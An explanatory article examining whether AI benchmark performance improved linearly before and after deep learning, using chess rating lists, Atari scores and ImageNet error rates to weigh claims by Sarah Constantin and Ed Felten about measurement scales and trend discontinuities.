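# Whether AI performance has improved linearly over time, before and after deep learning

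## What linear progress means and who claimed it

A performance trend in artificial intelligence (AI) is the path that the best scores on a task follow over the years. Each score is a performance measure, such as a chess program's rating from games against other programs, the number of mistakes an image recognition program makes when labelling a fixed collection of photographs, or a translation program's score for how closely its output overlaps with a human translation. The best result published by a given date is the state of the art at that date. In several fields, yearly plots of the state of the art fall close to a straight line, and in chess they do so over decades.

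People disagree about how much deep learning changed those lines. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network consists of simple numerical units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Researchers published a way to train many-layered networks in the mid-1980s (MIT Technology Review, 2017), but the method attracted little notice until a series of influential papers in 2012, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). It then spread unevenly through the field, so there is no single year in which to look for a break.

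If AI performance kept improving linearly after deep learning arrived, deep learning may have been the latest way of sustaining the earlier rate of progress, and that rate is a fair guide to the next few years. If the rate changed, the earlier record is a much weaker guide.

### Constantin's plots and the two versions of the claim

In *Performance Trends in AI* (January 2017), Sarah Constantin, a blogger who worked on applications of AI, gathered scores from games, vision, speech and language. She checked whether deep learning had done better in each field than the earlier trend predicted, and found that the answer varied by field.

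| Field | Arrival of deep learning in her record | Her reading in January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2011 | A jump |
| Image recognition | 2012 for photographs; 1998 or earlier for handwritten digits | A jump |
| Question answering | 2014 | No jump over the best systems of 2013 |
| Chess | 2015, in one engine well below the best | Roughly linear, no jump from deep learning |
| Go | AlphaGo, by early 2016 | Not clearly above trend, given the extra hardware and data |
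| Machine translation | 2016, in Google's system | Unclear, because the measures disagree |
| Arcade games | From the start of the record | No earlier systems to compare |

The date for Go is a little late, because several Go programs were already adopting neural networks before AlphaGo (Miles Brundage, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Future of Life Institute, 2016).

Her overall conclusion, the weak version of the claim, was that chess ratings and several language tasks had improved roughly linearly, and that deep learning had brought jumps in image and speech recognition but none that she could see in strategy games or language. This conclusion is more modest than it first looks, because deep learning had hardly been used in some of the fields where she saw no jump. The leading chess engines still worked by searching through possible moves, and the one deep learning engine on her list, Giraffe,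 played at about the level of the late 1990s. Her chart of SAT analogies, which are questions about pairs of words from the American college entrance test, contained no deep learning systems at all. Question answering is a better test, because neural networks were used there and at first produced no unusual improvement.

Constantin also attributed the straight lines to computing power, which had grown exponentially for decades under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Performance in games had risen with it. In her view, deep learning mattered because it let programs keep improving as they were given more hardware. She left open whether even the jumps in image and speech recognition exceeded what the additional processing power would have produced anyway.

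Some of what she wrote later in 2017 sounds stronger. The January post originally described image recognition as slowing down. After someone pointed out a problem with her choice of scale, she added a correction saying that, on a logarithmic scale, results in ImageNet, a yearly competition in labelling photographs, had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012. In February, in *more on progress in image recognition*, Constantin (2017) plotted six more sets of image results on that scale and judged some of them clearly linear. She concluded, "Progress since the advent of deep learning has been steady." The word "since" is important because most of the points on those charts came from deep learning systems, and the charts contain almost nothing from before deep learning arrived.

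In October 2017, in an online discussion of how far off general AI might be, she went further and wrote that the progress she saw on benchmarks was usually linear in processing power, and hence exponential in time. This made her question whether improvements in algorithms since backpropagation (the training method of the 1980s) had made much difference. Her doubt was about performance for a given amount of computing power, and she made an exception for young problems such as speech recognition and machine translation, which might be improving faster than Moore's law.

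The strong version of the claim holds that deep learning left the trend unchanged everywhere. Constantin did not write this in January, February or October. The closest statement is a paraphrase in *Taking AI Risk Seriously* (Raemon, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, which reported her as arguing that progress had been "fairly linear, even as we have incorporated deep learning". The paraphrase omits the jumps in image and speech recognition. Raemon was summarising in passing, and admitted to not knowing how much AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program that the company DeepMind had announced in October 2017, would change her opinion. But a reader who saw the argument only in this form would come away with the strong version.

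### Elo rating and log error

Progress is linear when equal stretches of time bring equal gains. Whether two gains are equal depends on the units, and most plots in this dispute use one of two units.

Chess players use the Elo rating, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected share of the points for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

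where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula. A lead of 100 points means an expected share of 64%, a lead of 200 means 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The best chess programs have historically gained about 50 points a year, according to the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten (2018), in *Singularity Skepticism 3*. At that rate, each year's best program should take about 57% of the points from its predecessor of the year before, and about 95% from the best program of ten years earlier.

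For tasks with right and wrong answers the raw measure is the error rate, or equivalently the accuracy. Constantin came to prefer log error, which is minus the logarithm of the error rate. Suppose that a system starts by getting 32% of its answers wrong and that its error rate halves every two years:

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy over two years | Log error (natural logarithm) | Gain in log error over two years |
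|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 68% | – | 1.14 | – |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | 16 points | 1.83 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 8% | 92% | 8 points | 2.53 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 4% | 96% | 4 points | 3.22 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 2% | 98% | 2 points | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 1 point | 4.61 | 0.69 |

Progress in the same systems appears to slow when plotted as accuracy, with a gain of 16 points in the first two years and one point in the last two, but log error follows a straight line. If the error rate instead drops by six points every two years, from 32% to 2%, accuracy rises in a straight line while log error falls faster and faster.

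Constantin switched to log error because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a plot of accuracy must eventually flatten, however fast the remaining errors disappear. That is a good reason to distrust a flattening curve of raw accuracy, but it doesn't show that log error is the true scale of ability. The last few errors on a test may be harder to eliminate than the earlier ones, or they may come from wrong labels in the answer key, and log error doesn't distinguish between the two.

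Elo and log error both measure proportional reductions in failure. Against a fixed, much weaker opponent, a program that halves the share of points it loses gains about 120 Elo points, whether the loss falls from 4% to 2% or from 2% to 1%. This is why Constantin could compare chess with image recognition and say that they looked alike.

### Trend lines, level shifts and slope changes

A trend line is the line that one fits to past results and extends to say what the next result should be. In symbols it is y = a + bt, where y is the score on the chosen scale, t is the year and b is the rate of progress per year. A new technique that arrives in year T can disturb the line in two ways:

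- a level shift adds a fixed amount c to every later score, so that y = a + bt + c;
- a slope change alters the rate itself, so that y = a + bt + d(t − T), where d is the extra progress per year.

If a field gains 50 Elo points a year, a level shift of 200 points puts it four years ahead of schedule permanently. A slope change from 50 to 75 points a year is barely visible in the first year, but after eight years it has also put the field 200 points ahead, and the lead keeps growing. The slope change matters more for forecasting but is harder to see at the time. A technique can produce both a level shift and a slope change.

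AI Impacts is a research project on the history and future of AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect, and measures its size as the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. This number is the distance above the trend line divided by the earlier rate b. Measuring in years makes it possible to compare a jump in chess with one in speech recognition, although the two fields use different scores.

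The unit is only as reliable as the trend line used to calculate it, and AI Impacts says that extrapolating past progress takes judgment. One of its pages puts a jump in computer chess ratings at a little over five years of progress and dates it to 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, using data from the same rating list, puts what looks like the same jump at four years and dates it to 2008. The estimates differ even though chess has an unusually long and regular record. The ImageNet competition had run for only two years when AlexNet, the deep learning system behind the jump in image recognition, entered in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore calls the shape of the earlier trend entirely ambiguous and assumes a straight line for simplicity.

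The size of a discontinuity, measured in years of progress, also depends on the scale. Suppose an error rate halves every two years, falling from 32% to 8% over four years, and a new system then immediately reaches 2%. On the log scale, this is two more halvings, or four years of progress. On the raw scale, the error rate had been falling by an average of six points a year, so the new system's six-point drop is one year of progress. If the threshold for a discontinuity were three years, the result would count as one only on the log scale.

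### Felten's argument about rescaling

In January 2018, Felten argued against the idea of a singularity, a runaway acceleration in AI. He had published a graph in which the Elo ratings of chess computers rose in a nearly straight line over several decades. From this he argued that exponential growth in the inputs to AI, such as computer speed, sometimes yields less than exponential growth in performance. Some readers objected to the scale he used, saying that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality.

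Felten accepted the mathematics. He defined a second rating, ExpElo, as the exponential of Elo. With 10 as the base and the usual factor of 400, a player with Elo rating R has an ExpElo rating of X = 10^(R/400), and A's expected share of the points against B is X_A / (X_A + X_B). Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings and ExpElo from their ratio, but their predictions for any game are identical. A gain of 50 Elo points a year is linear, yet in ExpElo it is exponential growth of about 33% a year, which doubles the rating roughly every two and a half years. In any field, the exponential of a measure that grows linearly will grow exponentially, and the logarithm of a measure that grows exponentially will grow linearly. The claim that AI has improved linearly therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies a scale.

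The same point resolves an apparent contradiction in Constantin's posts, which sometimes describe progress in games as linear over time and sometimes as exponential. She means Elo when she describes it as linear, and what she calls raw performance when she describes it as exponential.

Felten still thought that Elo was the right choice. Arpad Elo proposed his system long before anyone was arguing about the pace of AI, chess officials adopted it, and the U.S. Chess Federation sorts human players into classes that are each 200 points wide. Felten saw no reason to switch to another measure for machines. This is a sound argument against choosing a scale to suit one's conclusion, but a much weaker one about how to measure skill. The federation needed evenly spaced classes for human tournament players, and it doesn't follow that the step from 3,300 to 3,400 is as large an achievement as the step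 from 1,300 to 1,400.

A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that the choice between Elo and ExpElo misses the point because we only have an ordering of players from worse to better. Liedes argued that any number attached to that ordering is arbitrary, and so is the speed at which the number grows. Felten agreed that this was arguably correct for chess, but answered that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

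Game results do more than rank players. If A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, the Elo formula predicts that A will score 76% against C. Matches can prove that prediction wrong, so Elo ratings are more than arbitrary numbers that put the players in order. But matches can't settle whether to compare players' strength by difference or by ratio, and the shape of the curve over time depends on that choice. Error rates don't settle the shape for image recognition either. Felten and Constantin would both start from the share of wrong answers, but they could still disagree about whether progress was slowing if only one of them took its logarithm.

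Both chess scales also have a ceiling, because no program can play better than perfectly. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at a rating of about 3,600. The best conventional engine on Felten's graph was rated about 3,400, and he expected growth to stop within a few years on either scale. This kind of flattening, called saturation, comes from the test and should not be counted as a change in the slope of AI progress.

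Some comparisons do survive a change of scale. Suppose the error rate has been halving every two years and, on reaching 8%, begins to halve every year. The log error then starts to fall twice as fast, and so does the raw error rate, at about 5.5 points a year instead of 2.8. Any smooth rescaling stretches progress just before and just after a given moment by the same factor, so the ratio of the two rates doesn't change. Whether a field sped up when deep learning arrived is therefore a better question than whether thirty years of progress form a straight line. But results are noisy, so estimating a rate usually takes several years of data on either side, and over that time scores move far enough for the choice of scale to matter again.

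### What would refute each version

The weak version describes the record up to January 2017, so better data from those years could prove it wrong, but later results can't. It would be wrong about chess if ratings turned out to follow a clear curve on the Elo scale, and wrong about language if neural networks had beaten the earlier trend in some task before 2017 and Constantin's charts omitted it. It would also be wrong about image or speech recognition if a longer history of earlier results showed that the jumps there weren't real. Later results can test the forecast she drew from her plots, that more hardware and data would bring steady gains in narrow tasks, at least for a while.

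A single field can refute the strong version if its performance, on a scale chosen beforehand, shows a level shift or a slope change that coincides with the adoption of deep learning. By Constantin's own reading, there were already two such fields in January 2017, image recognition and speech recognition. Their jumps count against the strong version even if they came from extra computing power, because the strong version is about performance over time, and gains from hardware that only became useful through deep learning are part of deep learning's effect.

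The defender can also fall back on a narrower claim, that deep learning may have raised the level of performance in some fields but did not change the rate of progress in any of them. Only a lasting change in the rate would count against this claim, since a one-time jump is consistent with it. Testing it requires a field with several years of comparable results both before and after deep learning arrived, and with scores still well below the ceiling. ImageNet has too few earlier results, because only two of its competitions took place before deep learning arrived.

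## Chess ratings and Atari scores

Chess comes closest to meeting that requirement. Testers have rated chess programs since the 1980s, and the best programs did not use neural networks until the late 2010s. The record is weakest at its end, because programs may already have been close to perfect play when the best ones began using neural networks.

### The Swedish rating list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, after its Swedish name) has published a rating list since 1984. Its testers have programs play each other at a human tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours, then 20 moves in each further hour. In matches between PC programs, each program runs on its own machine, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*.

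A program's rating depends on its results and its opponents' ratings. Stockfish 16, for instance, took 58% of the points in its first 200 games, against opponents with an average rating of 3523. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a lead of about 56 points over those opponents, or a rating of about 3579. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) gives Stockfish 16 a rating of 3582, with a margin of error of about 50 points either way.

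Elo ratings measure only the differences between players, so the SSDF had to choose the overall level of its list, and it tried to match human ratings. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page, the association lowered the whole list several times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in all, and by another 100 in 2000 because the top programs were rated too high relative to humans. These corrections didn't change the gaps between programs, but a graph of the top ratings as originally published will show dips where no program got worse.

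AI Impacts took the year-end leaders for 1984 to 2018 from Wikipedia's copy of the list, without verifying them, and looked for jumps equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress. It found none, and called the record very regular except for a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress. The study measured departures from an assumed straight line in Elo. It is good evidence that chess ratings had few sudden jumps, but it didn't test whether a gentle curve would fit better.

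A reader of Sandin's post recalled that the list's leader in 1984, a Novag Super Constellation running at 4 MHz, was rated 1631. The leader at the end of 2023 was rated 3586, a gain of 1,955 points in 39 years, or about 50 a year, which matches Felten's rate. If 1631 is the rating as first printed, the later corrections make the gain look up to 280 points too small, and the true rate could be as high as about 57 points a year.

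### The jump of 2008

Constantin put the jump of 2008 down to hardware. Better hardware and a better program seem to have contributed about equally.

Katja Grace explained the jump in the SSDF list in her 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which AI Impacts quotes. The testers had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz Athlon computer to a 2.4 GHz Q6600 with four processor cores at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook the older Rybka 2.3.1. Grace separated the two effects by checking the lists of two other groups of testers, CCRL and CEGT. Those lists also jumped, although neither group had changed its hardware.

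*ELO progression measured by year*, a rebel13.nl table of each year's best engine on both lists, shows the size of those jumps. With programs running on one processor, Rybka 3 was 87 points above the best engine of 2007 on CCRL and 107 above it on CEGT. With four processors, the gains were 106 and 116. For the hardware, Grace used an SSDF report that the average program had gained 120 points at the time. Together, the two effects come to between 207 and 236 points. Subtracting the 50 points of an ordinary year leaves 157 to 186 points, or between three and four years of progress, close to the four years that AI Impacts measured.

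The SSDF also made a more direct comparison by running Rybka 3 on the old machine against strong rivals on the new one. Rybka scored 20–19 against Deep Shredder 11 and 20–20 against Zappa Mexico II, according to a post in the forum thread *Hardware vs Software*. A match of forty games has a margin of error of roughly 100 rating points, so these results show only that the better program and the faster computer had effects of similar size.

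Averaged over two years, the program's share of the jump disappears. Rybka 3 was still the best engine at the end of 2009, so the top rating didn't rise on either list that year. The average gain over 2008 and 2009 was 44 points a year on CCRL and 54 on CEGT, much the same as in other years. Rybka used no neural network, so chess ratings can jump by several years' worth of progress without deep learning, which matters when judging the smaller jumps that came later.

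### Giraffe and AlphaZero

Matthew Lai of Imperial College London created Giraffe, the deep learning engine on Constantin's list. It was rated 2412 in 2015, while Komodo 9.2, the best engine that year on CCRL's single-processor list, was rated 3261. Under the Elo formula, a player rated that far below its opponent is expected to score less than 1% of the points, so Giraffe did not advance the state of the art.

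Two years later, in December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a deep learning program that played chess at the top level. It learned by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move, and the program uses those probabilities to sample sequences of moves. Training raises the probability of the moves that led to good results. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion conventional engine, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

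In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Ken Regan, who builds statistical models of chess players' errors, wrote that AlphaZero's 64–36 win over Stockfish amounts to only about 100 Elo points, although the score looks like a rout. At 50 points a year, that is a two-year lead. Deep learning programs had gained about 1,100 points since Giraffe, but most of that gain was catching up.

Even the two years are open to doubt because of the match conditions. Regan listed the main complaints:

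- Stockfish had one minute for every move, whether the move was an obvious recapture or the crisis of the game.
- It played without its usual opening book and without its tables of perfect play for endgames with six or fewer pieces.
- Its 64 processor threads shared only one gigabyte of memory for storing evaluated positions, which critics said made deep searches less accurate.
- DeepMind had released only ten of the games, all of them wins for AlphaZero.

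Readers disagreed about how serious this was. One of Regan's readers doubted that DeepMind's paper meant a strictly fixed minute, and thought the small memory was an honest mistake. Another replied that "one minute per move" could hardly mean anything else, and that Stockfish's moves were well below its usual strength. A reader of Felten's post called the match manipulated and put AlphaZero's true rating at about 2780. Felten agreed that AlphaZero needed more testing but doubted that its rating was anywhere near that low. AlphaZero finished 100 points ahead, so a rating of 2780 would put the handicapped Stockfish at 2680, some 700 points below its rating on Felten's graph. Losing an opening book and some memory probably wouldn't lower Stockfish's rating that much. It could well lower it by several dozen points, though, and then much of AlphaZero's lead would come from the match conditions.

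### Leela Chess Zero and the new Stockfish

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but other programmers built Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program with the same design, so its strength could be measured for rating lists. In 2020, Stockfish 12 kept the engine's conventional search but added a small neural network (NNUE) that runs fast on an ordinary processor to help evaluate positions. The network has only a few layers, so it is debatable whether this counts as deep learning. Still, this was when the leading conventional engine began using neural networks, and the figures from rebel13.nl can be used to compare the rates of improvement before and after.

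| List | Average gain per year, 2006–2019 | Gain in 2020 | Gain in 2021, to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL, one processor | 40 | 38 | 27 |
| CCRL, four processors | 37 | 37 | 26 |
| CEGT, one processor | 46 | 125 | 55 |
| CEGT, four processors (from 2007) | 49 | 105 | 11 |

CEGT appears to show a level shift in 2020, and CCRL an ordinary gain. Much of the difference comes from the choice of engines for 2019. CCRL's leader that year was a December test version of Stockfish, while CEGT's was still Stockfish 10, which had led CCRL's list a year earlier. CEGT's 2020 gain therefore includes improvements already included in CCRL's 2019 gain. From Stockfish 10 to the best engine of 2020, about two years of development, single-processor ratings rose 94 points on CCRL and 125 on CEGT. The earlier rates would have produced gains of about 80 and 92 points. Neural evaluation thus put chess less than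 a year ahead of its earlier trend on either list.

The rest of the contrast probably comes from the rating formulas. CCRL calculates ratings with BayesElo and CEGT with Ordo, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman has suggested, according to rebel13.nl, that BayesElo counts draws double. From 2006 to 2021 the best single-processor engine gained 585 points on CCRL and 778 on CEGT, a third more, although both lists tracked much the same engines.

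On the Swedish list, Stockfish gained little when it added a neural network. Sandin gives Stockfish 11, the last version without one, 3529 points and Stockfish 12 3547, a difference well within the margins of error. Other programs gained more. Booot 7, the first version with neural evaluation, was rated 51 points above Booot 6.5. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) reports that Dragon, the neural version of Komodo, was more than 100 points stronger than the best Komodo without neural evaluation. Lc0 (Leela) led the list at the end of 2023, but it was only four points ahead of Stockfish 16 and ran on a graphics card, while Stockfish ran on an ordinary processor. There is no agreed way to equalize the two kinds of hardware. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, the chess programmer Ed Schröder wrote that Stockfish had beaten Leela in all of the last six finals of the Top Chess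 Engine Championship (TCEC), but he also asked whether 512 processor threads against eight graphics cards was a fair contest.

Dragon can serve as a fixed point of comparison for the years since then. At the end of 2023, Dragon 3.3 was 18 points behind the leader of the Swedish list. Graham Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (2026) lists the same version 95 points behind the leader in Chess324 and 103 behind in Fischer random chess, two variants that shuffle the pieces' starting positions. The lead over Dragon therefore grew by about 80 points in under three years, or about 30 a year. This estimate is rough and may be too high for ordinary chess, because unfamiliar starting positions lead to more decisive games, which widen rating gaps. It doesn't suggest that neural networks made chess programs improve faster from year to year.

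### The ceiling at perfect play

Felten's graph did not include AlphaZero, and some readers told him it had overturned his argument. Felten replied that the linear trend would soon end anyway, because ratings cannot rise beyond the level of perfect play.

Felten's argument for a nearby ceiling starts with a player who chooses a wrong move in 1% of positions. In 50-move games, this player makes about one mistake every two games. In the half of the games without a mistake, the player does as well as a perfect opponent and gets half the points on average, so the player scores at least 25% overall. That score corresponds to a deficit of about 190 Elo points, so perfect play can't be more than about 200 points above a player who errs this rarely. The best programs do err rarely. He put AlphaZero at perhaps 3500, halfway between Stockfish and his figure of 3600 for perfect play, and calculated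 that it would score 36% against a perfect player.

If chess ratings were near a ceiling, they could not have risen faster for long after 2017, however powerful deep learning was. That would explain why the explosion some readers expected did not happen. It would also make chess a poor place to look for a change in the rate of improvement.

Felten's figures aren't quite comparable, because the estimate of perfect play comes from Regan and Stockfish's rating comes from another source. Regan used TCEC ratings, which he considered closer to the human scale than CCRL's. Stockfish was rated 3226 by TCEC and over 3400 by CCRL. Regan supposed that a slightly randomised version of such an engine would score at least 10 to 15% against any strategy. That corresponds to a deficit of roughly 300 to 380 points, which puts the rating of perfect play between 3500 and 3600. He also found that players' ratings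 fall regularly enough as their errors increase to extrapolate to zero errors. On Regan's scale, then, Stockfish had about 300 to 380 points left to gain, or six to eight years of progress at the old rate.

Peter Gerdes, a reader, objected that mathematically perfect play does not earn the highest rating, because a player could do better by choosing, among equally sound moves, those most likely to lead a particular opponent into a mistake. Regan answered that his assumption covers any strategy, including that one, and that a program could refute the assumption by taking more than 90% of the points from a randomised Stockfish 8. In a related match on the Swedish list, reported by Sandin, Stockfish 16 beat Stockfish 8, the best engine of 2016, by 28 to 12 on identical machines. That 70% score implies a lead of about 150 points after seven years, whereas CCRL's earlier rate of 40 points a year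 would have produced 280. Forty games are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits a ceiling better than continued linear growth.

Today's ratings lie on both sides of 3600:

- On the Swedish list, Haworth (2019) marked Stockfish 10 as the first past 3500, at 3529, and Sandin and Haworth (2020) gave Stockfish 11 a first rating of 3558. The leader at the end of 2023 had 3586, a rise of 28 points in three and a half years.
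- On the blitz list of CCRL (2026), Stockfish 17.1 had 3792 in May 2026.
- In Fischer random chess, the leader in Banks's list of September 2026, an engine called Reckless, had 4101.

Each rating list has its own scale, so the higher figures don't refute the ceiling. Fast games and unfamiliar starting positions produce more mistakes, so the better program wins more often and its rating climbs further. The frequency of draws also matters a great deal. Regan noted that AlphaZero was less than 700 points ahead of the best humans in chess but more than 1,500 ahead in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and he attributed the difference to the many draws in chess. A figure of 3600 for perfect play is meaningful only for a particular list, time limit and set of opponents.

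Felten's forecast that ratings would flatten within a few years has had mixed success. From 2017 to 2021, the best single-processor engine on CCRL and CEGT kept gaining 39 and 65 points a year, respectively, about as fast as before or faster. The Swedish SSDF list did flatten, and the ceiling is one possible reason. Another is that its ratings had stopped benefiting from faster computers, since its fastest ordinary machine was a Ryzen 1800X in 2019 and still was at the end of 2023. One engine, Arasan 23.4, was rated 79 points higher on the Ryzen than on the older Q6600.

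On this evidence, Constantin was right that chess improved roughly linearly and that deep learning had brought no jump by January 2017. The later record also shows no lasting rise in the rate, but this only weakly supports those who say deep learning never changes it, since faster progress would have been hard to see with ratings already so close to their maximum.

### Atari scores

Atari video games pose the opposite problem: programs had plenty of room to improve, but there is no earlier trend. Researchers score a program on each game relative to a professional human tester:

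relative score = (program's score − score of random play) / (human's score − score of random play).

A score of zero means no better than pressing buttons at random, and a score of one means as good as the tester. Miles Brundage plotted these scores over time, and the curve looked exponential. Constantin used the rescaling argument again to reply that the same progress could still be linear in Elo. If one treats the relative score as a measure of playing strength, and it doubles every year, the corresponding Elo rating rises by 120 points every year.

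The conversion is less reliable for Atari than for chess. Atari programs play against the game, not each other, so there is no expected share of the points from which to calculate a rating. The scores also depend on how each game awards points. A program that finds a trick it can repeat may score many times the human total without being many times as skilful, while another game may have only a limited number of points to collect. And a program that does no better than random play has a relative score of zero or less, which has no logarithm. One can redraw Brundage's curve as a straight line, but that line isn't based on measured Elo ratings.

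Whichever scale one prefers, the series can't show what deep learning changed, because it begins with deep learning. The program behind the early results, from DeepMind, combined Q-learning, a method from 1989 for estimating how much future reward each action will bring, with a neural network that processed the images on the screen. In the notation used earlier, every result in the series comes after the year T in which the new technique arrived, so the trend is

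y = a + bt + c + d(t − T) = (a + c − dT) + (b + d)t.

A line through the results gives only the two sums in brackets. Suppose the fitted rate, b + d, is 120 points a year. Programs may already have been improving by 120 points a year, with deep learning adding nothing to the rate, or they may have been improving by 20, with deep learning adding 100. Both histories produce the same series after T, so no number of later results can distinguish between them. Only scores from several years of earlier programs, on the same games, could do that.

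## Error rates in image, speech and language tasks

Unlike the Atari games, image recognition has results from before deep learning, though the best-known series has only two years of them. The series comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. Each year from 2010 to 2017, research teams trained programs on about 1.2 million of these photographs and competed to sort new ones into 1,000 categories.

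### ImageNet

The competition scored programs by top-5 error. Each test photograph had one official label, even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple, so a program could name up to five objects and made an error only if the official label wasn't among them. Russakovsky and colleagues' *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account of the competition, reports that they also tried two other measures, which ranked the entries in the same order.

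No team entered a deep learning program in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). By 2013 the vast majority of entries, like AlexNet, used deep convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Log error | Gain in log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 1.27 | – |
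| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | 25.8% | 1.35 | 0.09 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 2.14 | 0.34 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 2.71 | 0.57 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 3.33 | 0.62 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 3.51 | 0.18 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 3.79 | 0.28 |

The error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and are for programs trained only on the competition's own photographs. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the 2016 figure from ImageNet's official results, and the 2017 figure from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu and colleagues, 2017). The gains are calculated from unrounded values.

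Constantin first plotted accuracy. The winning score rose from 72% in 2010 to 97% in 2016 and levelled off towards the end, plausibly in an S-shaped curve. When she plotted log error instead, she called the same progress roughly linear apart from one jump.

The table mostly supports the correction. The yearly gain in accuracy shrank from 9.4 percentage points in 2012 to 0.6 in 2016, but from 2012 to 2017 the log of the error rate fell by an average of 0.40 a year, so the error rate itself fell by about a third each year. But the choice of scale only partly explains her first impression. The gain in 2016, the last year on her chart, was also the smallest since deep learning arrived when measured on the log scale, and 2017 had the next smallest.

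By then programs had passed the usual human benchmark. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the better human annotator an error of 5.1%, and *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a program with 4.94% error in February 2015, between two competitions. The benchmark is one person's score, as the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* points out, so there is no reason for progress to stop there.

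The remaining errors were concentrated in a few kinds of photograph. The program in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* made no errors in 113 categories, but it missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants, partly because those photographs show several objects. Some of these photographs may be impossible to label as the answer key requires. If this is true of 1% of the test photographs, excluding them from every year's error would raise the gains for 2016 and 2017 to 0.26 and 0.46, but it would also raise those for 2014 and 2015 to 0.64 and 0.79, so a floor of this size would not explain the slowdown.

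### The jump of 2012

AI Impacts measured AlexNet's jump against the change from 2010 to 2011. The raw error fell by 2.4 percentage points in that year, and AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4, equal to 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. One year of progress was expected anyway, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. The same method gives four years using log error and six years using the reciprocal of the error rate.

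All of these figures rest on a single interval. Log error rose by 0.09 in that interval, but the yearly gains after 2012 ranged from 0.18 to 0.62, so one year's gain is a poor guide to the average rate at the time. Sampling error isn't the problem, since the test was large enough to fix each program's error to within about half a point. The problem is that 0.09 may have been the normal rate of the older methods or a slow year in a faster trend. Three assumptions about the true earlier rate lead to very different conclusions:

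| Assumed earlier rate (log error per year) | AlexNet's jump above trend | Jump in years | Average rate after 2012, relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.36 | 4.1 | 4.5 times |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 2 times |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.1 | the same |

AlexNet's gain of 0.45 was close to the average yearly gain over the next five years, so the size of the jump and the change in rate both depend on how fast the older methods were improving. Deep learning brought both a jump and a much faster rate if those methods were improving slowly, but neither if they were already improving by 0.40 a year. No assumed earlier rate gives a large jump followed by a return to that rate. If progress had gone back to 0.09 a year after AlexNet, the winning error in 2017 would have been 10.5%, more than four times the actual figure. The ImageNet results therefore don't support the claim that deep learning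 raised the level of performance but left the rate of improvement unchanged.

A level shift can take several years, though, as teams learn to build deeper networks, and during that time it looks like a faster rate of improvement. The smaller gains of 2016 and 2017 would fit this, but they still averaged 0.23 a year, more than double the only recorded gain from before deep learning.

The best losing entry of 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's 25.8%. Without AlexNet, the competition would have shown no progress in 2012, and improvement from conventional methods would have averaged only 0.04 a year since 2010. This comparison is rough, because the organisers changed the categories between 2010 and 2011 and again before the 2012 competition. The Xerox team, which won in 2011, had an error of 27.1% in 2012, so the later test may have been harder. But to keep up a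 rate of 0.40 a year, conventional methods would have had to reach about 17% on the 2011 categories, and nothing in the results suggests that they were close. Progress most likely accelerated, though two conventional winners are too few to prove it.

Growth in the number of teams also contributed to the improvement. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the competition attracted 21 teams in its first three years combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. With more teams, the best result improves faster even if the typical one doesn't. AlexNet's success probably attracted many of the new teams, so their contribution is still part of deep learning's effect on performance over time.

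The rate of improvement within the same competition depended heavily on the task. In localization, a program must name an object and also draw a box around it. The winning localization error fell from 34.2% in 2012 to 25.3% in 2014, a drop of 0.15 a year in log error, while log error for classification on the same photographs fell by 0.45 a year.

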